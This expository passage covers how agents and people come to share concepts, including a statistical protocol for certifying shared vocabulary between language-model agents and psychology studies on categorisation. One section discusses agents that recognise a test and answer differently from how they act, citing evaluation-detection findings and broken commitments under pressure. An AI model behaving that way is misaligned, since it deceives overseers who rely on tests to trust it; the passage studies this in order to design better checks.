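A program can also match vocabularies without looking at any objects. AgentMap (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to compare terms by their labels, synonyms and places in a hierarchy. For each term in one ontology, it finds the five terms in the other with the most similar wording or meaning, and uses the model to judge whether any of them is equivalent. If one is, the model checks whether a term directly above or below it fits better. If none is, the program searches up the hierarchy for the closest broader term.

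AgentMap found the correct equivalent for 94% to 98% of the terms that had one on three pairs of medical ontologies, and for 75% on a pair about food and healthy living. When the right answer was a broader term, it found that term in only 17% to 51% of cases across the four pairs.

Labels are useful because they are available even for terms that nobody has applied to a shared object, including the thousands of unused headings in GTT. They can also distinguish "excavations" from "Archaeology; the Netherlands", which was hardly possible with the Dutch books. A language model has learned from a great deal of text how people ordinarily use such words.

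Labels can't reveal that an agent uses a word in an unusual way. If A and B both use the word "bird", a program that compares only words would probably match their terms. If their ontologies included definitions, the program might detect a difference in meaning, provided that the definitions described how A and B actually classify animals. Otherwise, someone would have to show both agents an animal such as a bat and compare how they classify it.

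## Can two AI agents certify a shared vocabulary by testing it on shared instances?

Two AI agents built on large language models usually start with the same English words but may apply them differently. Suppose one agent sets a company's policy and tells another to "flag high-risk cases". If the first counts any concern as high risk and the second counts only severe dangers, the second will let through many cases that the first would have flagged, and neither will detect the mismatch.

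The standards agents use to exchange messages do little to prevent this. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 of them. Most deliver messages reliably and fix their format, but offer little support for clarifying a request or checking that both sides understand it the same way. For example, an agent can receive a well-formed instruction to book a flight to Springfield under a standard that doesn't prompt it to ask which Springfield.

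The example of the high-risk cases comes from *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* by Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), who propose testing the words beforehand. Their protocol builds on Quine's stimulus meaning, the pattern of inputs that prompt a speaker to assent or dissent. The agents must give matching verdicts on shared instances, but they don't have to work alike internally.

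### How a term qualifies

Both agents judge the same sample of instances, such as posts or transactions. For each term and each instance, an agent answers assent, dissent or neutral. A public ledger records the answers, so that an outsider can repeat the calculation. Three counts matter for each term:

- *k* is the number of instances on which both agents give a definite verdict, meaning assent or dissent.
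- *c* is the number of contradictions, where one agent assents and the other dissents.
- *n* is the number of instances on which at least one agent gives a definite verdict.

The observed contradiction rate is *c*/*k*, and the coverage is *k*/*n*. Since the true contradiction rate may be higher than the observed one, the protocol uses an upper confidence limit called the Wilson bound. With *p̂* standing for *c*/*k*, it is:

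*u* = [*p̂* + *z*²/2*k* + *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*k* + *z*²/4*k*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*k*)

The value of *z* sets the confidence level and is about 1.645 for 95%. A term qualifies if *u* is at most a chosen threshold and its coverage is at least a chosen minimum. With a threshold of 5%, one contradiction in 100 comparisons is acceptable because *u* is 4.4%, but two are too many because *u* rises to 5.9%.

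A more familiar formula for the upper limit, *p̂* + *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*k*), would not work here because it gives zero whenever there are no contradictions, so a term would qualify after a single agreement. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and notes that the Wilson formula does better on small samples.

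The agents then use only the qualifying terms for decisions they need to agree on. They can still use the others for exploration and low-stakes messages.

The contradiction rate misses some of what people would ordinarily call disagreement. If one agent assents and the other is neutral, coverage falls but the contradiction rate doesn't change. In the simulations described below, coverage only had to reach 10%. Suppose the policy agent has a definite verdict on whether each of 600 cases is high-risk, while the other agent has one on only 60 flagrant cases, and they agree on all 60. Coverage is 10% and *u* is 4.3%, so the term qualifies. If the second agent flags only the cases to which it assents, it will miss every other case that the policy agent wanted flagged. Requiring higher coverage would prevent this.

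Testing on shared instances wouldn't help with rare terms, because the test counts it as agreement when both agents definitely say that a term doesn't apply. Suppose 1% of posts are spam, and a perfect judge is compared with an agent that never calls anything spam. After 118 comparisons, "spam" would qualify as shared vocabulary about 88% of the time.

### Six colour terms

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the protocol on pairs of simulated agents with a vocabulary of six colour terms. Each run used 400 events to test the terms and 600 held-out events to measure how often the agents contradicted each other afterwards. To imitate the unreliability of real models, the simulation made 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest. The threshold was 5%, at 95% confidence.

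| How the agents differ | Contradictions with all six terms | Contradictions with qualifying terms | Average number of qualifying terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by random noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| On some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Randomly different policies | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Noise explains nearly all of the remaining 2% disagreement. If each agent has 1% of its verdicts reversed, two identical agents will disagree on about 2% of the instances (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). So the protocol removed almost all the disagreement from real differences between the agents.

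It did this by shrinking the vocabulary. When the agents had randomly different policies, no term qualified in 95 of the 100 runs. Agents with no qualifying terms have nothing to contradict each other about, so the 1.8% figure must come from the other five runs. An empty vocabulary is still a useful result, because an operator can learn from it not to let these agents rely on each other's words.

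The first row is more troubling, because more than a third of the terms failed even though the agents had identical policies. They failed because the simulation tested each term on only some of the 400 events to save effort, and a small sample can't reliably distinguish a true contradiction rate of 2% from one of 5%. With 118 comparisons, a term qualifies if it has at most two contradictions, which happens only about 59% of the time when the true rate is 2%. With 400 comparisons, it would qualify about 94% of the time.

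*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in certifying that a language model's failure rate is below a threshold. The test limits the risk of passing an unreliable model, but a small sample reduces its power, which is its chance of passing a reliable one.

In the simulations, a term qualified about 63% of the time when the agents had the same policy and about 3% of the time when their policies were randomly different. Qualifying therefore favours the same policy by roughly 20 to 1. Failing is weaker evidence of different policies, at about 2.6 to 1, because terms failed about 37% of the time even when the policies were the same. These ratios apply only to identical versus randomly different policies, and the evidence would be much weaker for distinguishing policies that differ only slightly.

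Asking one agent about the same instances twice would help to show whether a term failed because of noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses such a check, called a null test, when looking for changes in a model's behaviour. It also cites measurements in which an unchanged version of an OpenAI model disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. An agent that contradicts itself 7% of the time would usually fail a 5% threshold against an exact copy.

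Noise also limits how strict the threshold can be. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest 2% to 5% for safety-critical applications and 10% to 20% for exploratory ones. With a 2% threshold, a term needs at least 133 comparisons without a contradiction to qualify. Identical agents with the noise in the simulations would complete 133 comparisons without a contradiction only about 7% of the time.

### Two language models

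Schoenegger and colleagues also tested the protocol on two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They fine-tuned each copy on 150 examples of content moderation, with different mixtures of labels so that the copies would develop different policies. The vocabulary was "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". They tested the terms on 120 made-up scenarios and this time set the threshold at 6%.

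Two of the six terms qualified, "benign" with no contradictions and "sensitive" with a contradiction rate of 2%. On 50 held-out scenarios, the models contradicted each other 5.3% of the time with all six terms and 2.6% with only the two that qualified, which Schoenegger and colleagues report as a 51% reduction.

Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% can mean only one or two contradictions, such as two in 76. With 76 comparisons, a third contradiction would have raised the rate to 3.9% and cut the reduction to about 25%. By the protocol's formula, two contradictions in 76 comparisons give an upper bound of 7.6%, which is above both the 6% threshold and the 5.3% rate that the models had without restriction.

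The threshold probably mattered too. If the confidence level was again 95%, a rate of 2% for "sensitive" means two contradictions in about 100 comparisons. With a 5% threshold, the term would have needed at least 118 comparisons, and there were only 120 scenarios.

The experiment shows that the protocol can run on real language models, but gives little evidence of how much it helps them. It also left the two models with only "benign" and "sensitive" as dependable terms. Neither could rely on the other's use of "spam" or "escalate", so they could no longer dependably discuss most of what a moderator needs to talk about.

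### Fifty-two agreements

Schoenegger and colleagues state a guarantee that if a term qualifies, its true contradiction rate is no higher than the threshold, with at least the chosen confidence. They derive this from the Wilson bound, which is an approximation and doesn't quite support the guarantee.

When there are no contradictions, the formula reduces to *z*²/(*k* + *z*²), which at 95% confidence falls below 5% after 52 comparisons. The exact calculation, which uses the probability of an unbroken run of agreements, requires 59. A term with a true contradiction rate of 5% has a 0.95⁵² chance, about 6.9%, of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction, but the guarantee allows only 5%. The chance of passing also exceeds 5% at the smallest samples for which the formula allows one or two contradictions.

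| Contradictions | Comparisons needed (Wilson) | Comparisons needed (exact) | Chance that a term with a true rate of 5% qualifies at the Wilson minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 87 | 93 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 118 | 124 | 6.2% |

The excess depends on the sample size. With between 59 and 86 comparisons, a term still needs a perfect record to qualify, and a term with a true rate of 5% qualifies less than 5% of the time. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) shows that the reliability of such bounds rises and falls in a saw-tooth pattern as the true rate changes. The Wilson bound sometimes falls below its stated confidence, while an older method, the Clopper-Pearson bound, never does. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (Liu and Kott) compared one-sided limits and also found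 that the Clopper-Pearson bound always reached its stated level, though it was often too cautious. The "exact" column in the table uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, so an operator can fix this part of the guarantee by making six or seven more comparisons per term.

Even with a better bound, the guarantee covers only one term at a time. Suppose all six terms have true disagreement rates of 5% and each has a 5% chance of qualifying. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one term qualifies is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. To keep that chance below 5%, an operator could divide the 5% among the six terms, and each would then need 94 agreements in a row instead of 59.

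The share of qualifying terms that are good depends on how many of the candidates were good, so the guarantee does not ensure that this share is at least 95%. Suppose 100 candidates all have true rates just above 5%. About five will qualify under the exact test, even though all of them are over the threshold. As *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) explains, Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2005 that confidence intervals lose their stated reliability when people keep only a selected few. They recommend wider intervals when only a small share of the candidates is selected.

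Decisions often involve several terms. Suppose both agents escalate a post if it falls under any of four terms, each with a true contradiction rate of 5%. If the contradictions fall on different posts, the agents could reach opposite decisions on up to 20% of posts. Schoenegger and colleagues' result about decisions covers only conclusions about individual terms.

### When the agents change

A qualifying term may stop being reliable when someone updates one of the agents or gives it new instructions. The protocol therefore periodically retests the terms on fresh instances and removes any that no longer qualify.

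In another simulation, Schoenegger and colleagues made one agent's use of a term drift at time step 10 of 50. When the shared vocabulary stayed fixed, contradictions rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Re-testing removed the drifted term, which cut the average vocabulary from 4.4 terms to 3.5 and brought contradictions back to about 2%.

An operator who watched only the overall contradiction rate might not have worried, since 4.6% is still below the 5% threshold. But if one term out of 4.4 caused the whole increase, its own contradiction rate must have been about 13%. This is a good reason to check terms separately, even though it takes more comparisons.

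Re-testing can also miss a change if the test conditions differ from the conditions of use. Kaplan fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A test with reasoning switched on would therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves if an operator later switches reasoning off to save money.

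Schoenegger and colleagues suggest recovering a lost term by having one agent adopt the other's usage. The agent with the larger number of definite verdicts on record sets the standard, and both then retake the test on fresh instances. In the simulation, this brought the vocabulary back up to 4.0 terms. But having more verdicts that are definite doesn't show that an agent uses a term well, because an agent that says yes to everything has a definite verdict on every instance.

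It's also unclear how readily language models would adopt a partner's usage through conversation alone. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had pairs of GPT-5 agents repeatedly describe abstract shapes to each other. Human pairs who play this game gradually settle on short names, such as "the dinosaur". The GPT-5 agents succeeded in 95% of rounds but kept giving long descriptions. Agents from different pairs, which had never talked to each other, overlapped in wording as much as partners did. This suggests that the overlap came from their common training and the task rather than from agreement between partners. Fine-tuning or explicit instructions might still change how an agent uses a term, but the study didn't test that.

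### What a certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to instances drawn from the same source as the test. In the park, Agents A and B could certify "bird" by agreeing about 59 animals in daylight, but the certificate wouldn't cover the animals they see at dusk, when bats come out. It also wouldn't show which rule either agent uses, which the protocol isn't designed to determine.

Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that a word's meaning can depend on context. "Sensitive" may mean one thing in medicine and another in politics, so a test on medical posts alone wouldn't support using the word for political ones. They also point out that two agents might agree about "high" and about "risk" but not about "high-risk", so important compounds need their own tests.

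Even the layout of the task can change how a model applies a term. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to label the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech or not. They kept the definitions the same but varied whether each model saw one tweet or six at a time, whether it also labelled offensive language in the same request, and whether it had to state its confidence. Across all the models and layouts, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. For the hate speech and offensive language labels together, typical chance-corrected agreement was 0.91 between repeated runs of one layout and 0.76 between different layouts for the same model.

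Showing six tweets at a time raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Two agents could therefore agree on posts shown one at a time and then disagree when an operator sends both of them the same posts in batches, even though neither agent has changed. The test should present posts in the same layout that the agents will see in their work.

A certificate also covers only two agents. Suppose A and B contradict each other on at most 5% of instances, and so do B and C. If all three always give definite verdicts, A and C can contradict each other on at most 10%, because B must contradict one of them whenever they do. This limit doesn't hold if B is often neutral, because A and C might contradict each other on the instances where B is neutral.

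### Whether agents act as they answer

The protocol assumes that agents answer the test as they would act in use. Schoenegger and colleagues thought that deliberate cheating was probably beyond current systems. To cheat, an agent would have to recognise the test, work out how its answers would affect its later access, keep up the pretence throughout, and then switch back to its real usage. Current models can do at least the first step. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that all twelve models they examined performed well above chance at distinguishing records of tests from records of real use.

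The assumption can also fail without any plan to deceive. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three language models strongly committed to comply in every run but broke that commitment under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, which is comparable to the whole 5% threshold.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their actions. When the agents had to mark their decision explicitly, the two differed in 0.7% of cases for one model and 1.8% for another. The initial rates of 26.4% and 22.0% were mostly measurement error, because the program that read the agents' reasoning often picked out an action they had mentioned but not chosen.

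The two findings are compatible, since an agent may carry out a decision it has just stated and still break an earlier commitment under pressure. A certificate is more like the earlier commitment, because the agents give their verdicts well before they act on the terms. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest testing at random times and holding back some instances. An operator could also send both agents some ordinary cases without announcing a test, and compare which ones each agent flags.

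## Do agents who agree on the instances also agree on what makes them instances?

Two agents who certify "high-risk" as a shared term flag nearly the same cases, but they may do so for different reasons. To check, a researcher has to compare their rules as well as their verdicts. This is easy with simulated agents, because the program stores their rules, but harder with people, who can only report what they think their rules are.

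### Agents that learn to agree

Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat (2021), in *Knowledge Improvement and Diversity under Interaction-Driven Adaptation of Learned Ontologies*, simulated agents that learn separately and then have to work together. The objects in their world differ in which of three, four or five properties they have. There is one object for every combination, so five properties give 2⁵ = 32 objects. Each object has one correct decision, for example to hunt it, collect it or leave it alone.

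Each agent starts with the correct decisions for a sample of the objects. From these it learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a decision. An agent whose sample is a rock, a tiger and a rabbit may learn to leave anything that can't move, to leave anything that moves and has sharp nails, and to hunt the rest. Another agent, whose sample is only a rabbit and a tree, may learn to hunt anything that has eyes. The program turns each decision tree into an ontology by making every branch a class, such as "can move and has sharp nails".

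The agents then meet in random pairs. Before each meeting, both make decisions about a set of objects and score a point for each correct one. They then compare their decisions about a single object. If they agree, nothing changes. If one would hunt a lion and the other would leave it, the agent with the lower score takes the other agent's definition of the class it put the lion in and uses it to split its own class in two. An agent that used to hunt everything with eyes now makes an exception for things that can move and have sharp nails. Unlike programs that match two fixed vocabularies, these agents revise their own classes.

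The researchers ran the simulation 5,400 times, with between 2 and 40 agents and 40,000 meetings in each run. At the start, the agents agreed a little under half the time. Over a whole run, groups of 40 agreed in 96% of meetings and groups of two in almost all of them. Yet in 90.78% of the runs, the agents did not end up with the same ontologies.

More meetings would not have removed these differences. In a run with two agents and five properties, each object came up about 1,250 times, so the agents had already compared their decisions on every object possible in their world. They were like two people who sort polygons, one by the number of angles and the other by the number of sides.

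The agents could also agree and still be wrong. Their average accuracy rose from 56% to 79%, but with two agents it rose only from 57% to 61%. In 3.5% of the runs, accuracy fell. This could happen when an agent was right about the object under discussion but gave up its correct decision because mistakes about other objects had given it a lower score.

### How far apart the ontologies were

The researchers measured the distance between two ontologies as follows:

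distance = 1 − (number of equivalent classes) / (number of classes in the larger ontology)

Two classes are equivalent if their definitions pick out the same combinations of properties. The distance between two agents is 0 if they have all the same classes, and it approaches 1 as they have fewer in common.

| Properties | Average distance at the start | Average distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
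| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

When objects have more properties, agents can reach the same decision in more ways. Suppose the right decision depends only on whether an object can move. One agent tests for movement straight away. Another first tests whether the object has eyes, then tests for movement whatever the answer was. If movement were the only property, both agents would have to start with it.

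This example also shows how strict the measure is. The agent that tests only for movement has three classes: everything, things that move and things that don't. The other agent has seven, such as "has eyes and can move", but none that contains all the things that move. Only "everything" is in both ontologies, so one needless test produces a distance of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. The 90.78% figure uses an even stricter standard, since a run counts towards it if just one agent has one unmatched class. The average distances are better evidence that the differences were substantial.

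Agents that had learned more before they met ended up with less similar ontologies. The final distance between ontologies averaged 0.54 when the agents started with half of the objects and 0.35 when they started with a tenth. This is probably because an agent with little experience has few classes of its own and builds much of its ontology from definitions it borrows. Once two agents make the same decisions, neither has any reason to borrow more.

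### Two routes to one decision

Bourahla and colleagues illustrate their result with two agents' ontologies based on three properties, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Both agents choose decision *D*₁ exactly when *p*₁ holds and neither *p*₂ nor *p*₃ does, and otherwise choose *D*₂. Suppose *p*₁ is "can move", *p*₂ is "has spines" and *p*₃ is "is poisonous", while *D*₁ is to hunt and *D*₂ is to leave. Both agents then hunt only things that can move, have no spines and aren't poisonous, such as rabbits.

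The spines-first agent leaves alone anything with spines and hunts anything else that can move and isn't poisonous. The movement-first agent leaves alone anything that can't move. If an object can move, the agent checks whether it is poisonous, and looks for spines only if it isn't. Both agents leave a poisonous cactus alone, the first because it has spines and the second because it can't move.

The spines-first agent has five classes and the movement-first agent has seven. Only two are equivalent, "everything" and the class of things to hunt, so the distance is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. The agents agree completely about what to hunt, but they divide the things they leave alone into different classes.

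### When a property is hidden

Agents who agree on the instances but disagree on what makes them instances can behave differently if they can't observe every property. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) point out that decision trees which make the same predictions when all values are known can behave differently when some are missing.

Suppose it is too dark to see spines. The movement-first agent can still use its first test to leave everything that can't move, and its second to leave everything that can move but is poisonous. It gets stuck only on things that can move and aren't poisonous. The spines-first agent gets stuck on every object because it can't complete its first test. The table shows how many of the eight kinds of object each agent can decide about when one property is hidden, assuming the spines-first agent knows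 that "can move and isn't poisonous" is false if either part is false.

| Hidden property | Spines-first agent | Movement-first agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can move | 6 | 0 |
| Has spines | 0 | 6 |
| Is poisonous | 6 | 4 |

An observer who sees only the agents' decisions can therefore tell the agents apart by hiding a property of an object from them, even though they make the same decision about every object they can see in full.

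This works only if the agents follow their trees step by step. An agent that couldn't see whether a cactus had spines might instead work out what it would do in each case. It would leave the cactus either way, because a cactus can't move. An agent that reasons this way can decide about six of the eight kinds of object, whichever property is hidden and whichever tree it started with. McTavish and colleagues developed a similar method, which rewrites each tree as a logical formula so that trees with the same predictions get the same formula. They found that trees were then surprisingly robust to missing values. If both agents used such formulas, hiding a property would no longer reveal which tree each had learned.

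### Do people who judge examples alike weigh features alike?

Psychologists can compare people's rules by asking them which features matter. Hampton and Passanisi (2016), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, tested whether people who judge examples alike also judge features alike. If two people both consider hiking a more typical sport than billiards, one would expect both to think being good for fitness matters more than requiring specific skills.

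They called judgements of examples "extensional" and judgements of features "intensional", using the words more loosely than philosophers do. How typical something is of a category isn't quite the same as whether it belongs. In data that the psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg published in 1978, people were usually more likely to include more typical items in a category. But although bats were moderately typical of birds, hardly anyone counted them as birds.

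Hampton and Passanisi asked their first sample, students in Sicily, to rate how typical twelve examples were of each of six categories: insects, sports, fish, tools, science and vegetables. For each category, the students also rated how important twelve features were for deciding whether something belonged to it. Two weeks later they did both tasks again. The correlation between a student's ratings on the two occasions averaged about 0.6 for each task, compared with about 0.35 between the ratings of different students. So the students differed in stable ways, not just because of noise in their ratings.

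For each category, the researchers then measured how similarly each pair of students rated the examples and how similarly the same pair rated the features. Twenty students remained after the exclusions, which gave 190 pairs. If people who agree about examples also agree about features, pairs who are more similar than average on one task should be more similar than average on the other.

Two careful students might answer more like each other than like a careless one, whether the question is about examples of fish or features of sports. To control for this, the researchers correlated similarity on one task in one category with similarity on the other task in a different category. If agreement on examples is linked to agreement on features, the correlation should be higher within a category than between categories.

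| Sample | People analysed | Correlation within a category | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 2A | 29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2B | 28 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 25 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

None of the five samples showed a significant link, though sample 3, in which the students ranked the items instead of rating them, came closest. In samples 2A and 2B, the students did the two tasks on different occasions. Sample 4 came from an unpublished study that Hampton ran in London around 1985, with ten categories and different instructions.

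In the first sample, five students appeared to have copied from one another. Including them raised the correlation within a category from 0.07 to 0.15, but it raised the control just as much, from 0.09 to 0.17, because students who copy resemble each other on everything. Without the control, the first increase might have been mistaken for a link.

Noise alone can't explain the low correlation, although it could hide a weak link. In the first sample, the reliability of the similarity scores was 0.43 for examples and 0.49 for features. With scores that unreliable, even a perfect link would produce a correlation of only about √(0.43 × 0.49), or 0.46, and the observed correlation was far below that.

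The choice of examples may also have made a link harder to find, at least for vegetables. In the first two studies, the features used for vegetables barely predicted which of the twelve vegetables were typical (a correlation of 0.14), so it would be hard to guess someone's typicality ratings from their views on the features. For fish, the correlation was 0.90, but pairs of people who agreed about which fish were typical were still hardly more likely than other pairs to agree about the features.

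Hampton and Passanisi suggest that people use different kinds of knowledge to judge how typical an instance is and to judge which features matter. Someone may compare wrestling with sports they remember when judging whether it is a typical sport, but draw on general beliefs about what sport is for when judging whether exertion matters. If so, people's answers about which features matter are a poor guide to how they classify things.

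A later experiment that Hampton describes did find a weak link. 188 students judged sports and fish, doing the two tasks for each category one after the other. With the usual instructions, the correlation was 0.25 for sports and 0.29 for fish, against a control of 0.16. Telling students to connect the two tasks should have strengthened the link, but the correlation fell to 0.03 for sports and 0.24 for fish. The standard deviation of these correlations was about 0.09, so the strength of the link remains uncertain.

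### A person's own features

In *Relationship between Extensions and Intensions in Categorization* (2018), Djalal, Hampton and colleagues asked people whether things belonged to a category, rather than how typical they were. In their first study, 16 people listed the features they would use to explain words such as "fruit", "vehicles" and "guitars". They then saw 15 pictures for each word and picked out the ones that belonged. A separate group judged which features applied to which pictures.

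When the researchers compared pairs of people, they again found no link between how similar two people's category judgements were and how similar their features were. The correlation was −0.07 when they counted the features that both people had listed, and 0.03 when they compared how well each person's features applied to the pictures.

The researchers then tested this more directly. For each person, they scored every picture by how many of that person's own features applied to it. If someone had described fruit as sweet and juicy, an orange would score high and a carrot low. They used these scores to predict which pictures the same person had picked out. To see whether it mattered whose features they used, they then randomly paired each person's features with somebody else's category judgements, and repeated this 1,000 times. In about 99% of the repetitions, the features had less predictive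 weight than when paired with the person's own judgements.

In a second study with a different method, 75 people said which features on a list were true of insects, tools and sciences, and then classified 24 items for each category. There was again almost no correlation between pairs of people. But in every repetition, the features a person endorsed predicted that person's own judgements better than other people's.

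Both results can hold because different features can lead to the same verdicts. Suppose three people look at pictures of a pigeon, a penguin, a bat and a dog. Ann goes by feathers, Ben by beaks and Carl by flight. Ann and Ben both pick out the pigeon and the penguin, while Carl picks out the pigeon and the bat. Each person's feature predicts all four of their own verdicts, and Carl's is a poor guide to what Ann or Ben will pick. But no two of them use the same feature, so comparing features wouldn't show that Ann and Ben agree on every picture and that Carl disagrees with both of them on some.

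That can't be the whole explanation. The measure based on how features apply to pictures would count feathers and beaks as alike, since they apply to the same two animals, but it also showed hardly any link between pairs of people.

Djalal and colleagues point to disagreements about which things have which features. Two people may both think that a sport requires physical effort but disagree about whether darts does, and so classify darts differently. One person with unusual views about this also distorts every pair that includes them, which is 15 pairs in a group of 16. The direct test pools everyone's judgements, so a few unusual people have less effect. Djalal and colleagues also estimate that the correlations from the earlier experiments would average about 0.35 if corrected for unreliable measurement. Hampton thinks the most likely explanation is that comparing pairs of people isn't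 sensitive enough.

So the features people name do have some bearing on their verdicts, but we can infer little from two people's unusually close agreement about examples as to whether they would name the same features. This applies to differences between people from the same community, who already have much in common. In the Sicilian samples, different people's ratings of features correlated at about 0.3 on average.

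People also leave out many of the features they use to categorise things. In the first study, features listed only by other people predicted a person's category judgements more than twice as strongly as the features that person had listed. In the second study, people only had to recognise features on a list, and the ones they rejected had no significant effect on their judgements. An investigator who wants to know someone's rule may therefore learn more by asking about specific features than by asking for a definition.

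### How many variants of a concept are there?

A researcher can count the different ontologies in a simulation, but has to estimate how many variants of a concept exist in a human population. In the study of similarity judgements described earlier, Marti and colleagues asked each participant 36 questions about a single target word. A program then sorted the participants for each word into groups whose members tended to give the same answers.

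The program uses each group's typical answers to predict individual answers, and these predictions are poor if everyone is in one group. Giving everyone a separate group would make the predictions perfect but explain nothing, so the program favors fewer groups and adds one only if the answers justify it. It allows for people sometimes changing their answers when a question is repeated. With about 90 participants per word, it found between 5 and 13 groups for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians.

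To estimate how many variants the sample had missed, the researchers used a method that ecologists developed for counting species. If many of the species in a sample turn up only once, there are probably more that haven't turned up at all. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimated total = groups found + [(*n* − 1)/*n*] × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *n* is the number of people, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of groups with exactly one and two members. Suppose 90 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two members. The estimate is 10 + (89/90) × 16/4, or about 14. A refined version of this formula gave estimates of up to about 50 variants for some words.

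The chance that two randomly chosen people had the same variant was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians, so no variant was shared by nearly everyone.

In a second experiment, 1,000 other people said whether each of 105 features applied to an animal or politician, and the program found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were split on whether they are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of that disagreement may be about what "graceful" means. Disagreement about whether seals are graceful, like disagreement about similarity, would rarely affect which animals people count as seals.

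### Where people disagree about instances

In *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) asked 104 people to judge ten cases for each of ten words. For example, participants decided whether dusk is day or night, whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, and whether stealing a thief's stolen property is justice or injustice. Each case appeared a second time in different words, and participants repeated their first answer 86% of the time.

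The researchers sorted the participants with a similar method and estimated that each word had about five variants, or about seven if the program wasn't set to favor fewer groups. These figures can't be compared directly with those for animals and politicians, because this study used fewer people and fewer questions per word. The researchers also chose borderline cases to bring out as much disagreement as they could, so the result is evidence that people draw boundaries in different places, but not that they often disagree in daily life.

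The linguist William Labov studied such boundaries in 1973. According to Martí and colleagues, he asked people whether objects of varying height and width were cups or bowls. People agreed about objects with extreme proportions and disagreed more about those in between.

This is what we would expect if people's rules are similar but not identical. Suppose one person calls something a bowl if it is more than one and a half times as wide as it is tall, and another only if it is more than twice as wide. They will agree about typical mugs and soup bowls, and disagree only about objects whose proportions fall between the two limits.

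McCloskey and Glucksberg asked students to classify lists of items that included many borderline cases, and repeated the task a month later. The students changed some of their answers, but they were considerably more consistent with themselves than with one another. At least some of the disagreement about borderline cases therefore reflects lasting differences between people rather than indecision.

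Borderline cases show which criteria people use better than typical ones do, because typical examples satisfy many criteria at once. Football involves exertion, skill, competition and rules, so people will call it a sport whichever of these they care about most. Darts and hiking each meet only some of these criteria, so whether people call them sports depends more on which criteria they care about. Hampton and Passanisi describe a 2013 study in which Verheyen and Storms found that one group of people counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time but hiking only 40% of the time. Another group showed the reverse pattern.

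Verheyen and Storms hadn't asked these people which features mattered to them, so we can only guess that the first group cares more about skill and the second about exertion. Hampton and Passanisi did ask. Their categories included sports, and the examples in their Sicilian samples included both darts and hiking. For sports, the correlation between agreement about examples and agreement about features was 0.04 or less in all five of their samples.

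## Does a test of understanding made for people work on a language model?

Teachers judge whether a student understands a concept from a few answers. A student who can explain what a haiku is and write one about rain probably has the right idea. Developers often give language models the same exams that people take, such as medical exams and American high-school tests, and treat a good score as evidence of the same understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) sets out what must be true for that inference to be sound.

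### Keystone sets

Their framework covers any text that bears on a concept, including both examples and definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that labels each such text valid or invalid. One interpretation, *c*, is correct, and every other is a misunderstanding. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of texts that meets this condition for every interpretation *f* that a person might have:

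if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

A keystone set is a minimal set of items that nobody who misunderstands the concept in a human way can get entirely right. It is minimal because, if any item were left out, someone could misunderstand the concept in such a way and still get the rest right. In effect, it is a teaching set that distinguishes the correct interpretation from people's mistaken ones.

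Keystone sets can be small because people's mistakes follow patterns. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. Every haiku this person writes will be wrong in the same way. Suppose the only other mistake people make is to call any three-line poem a haiku. The table shows how someone would classify three poems if they made either of these mistakes, or one of two mistakes that people don't make. The numbers at the top are the syllable counts for each line.

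| Interpretation of "haiku" | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 7-5-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no |
| Lines of five, eight and five syllables | no | yes | no |
| Any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Three lines with 17 syllables in total | yes | no | yes |
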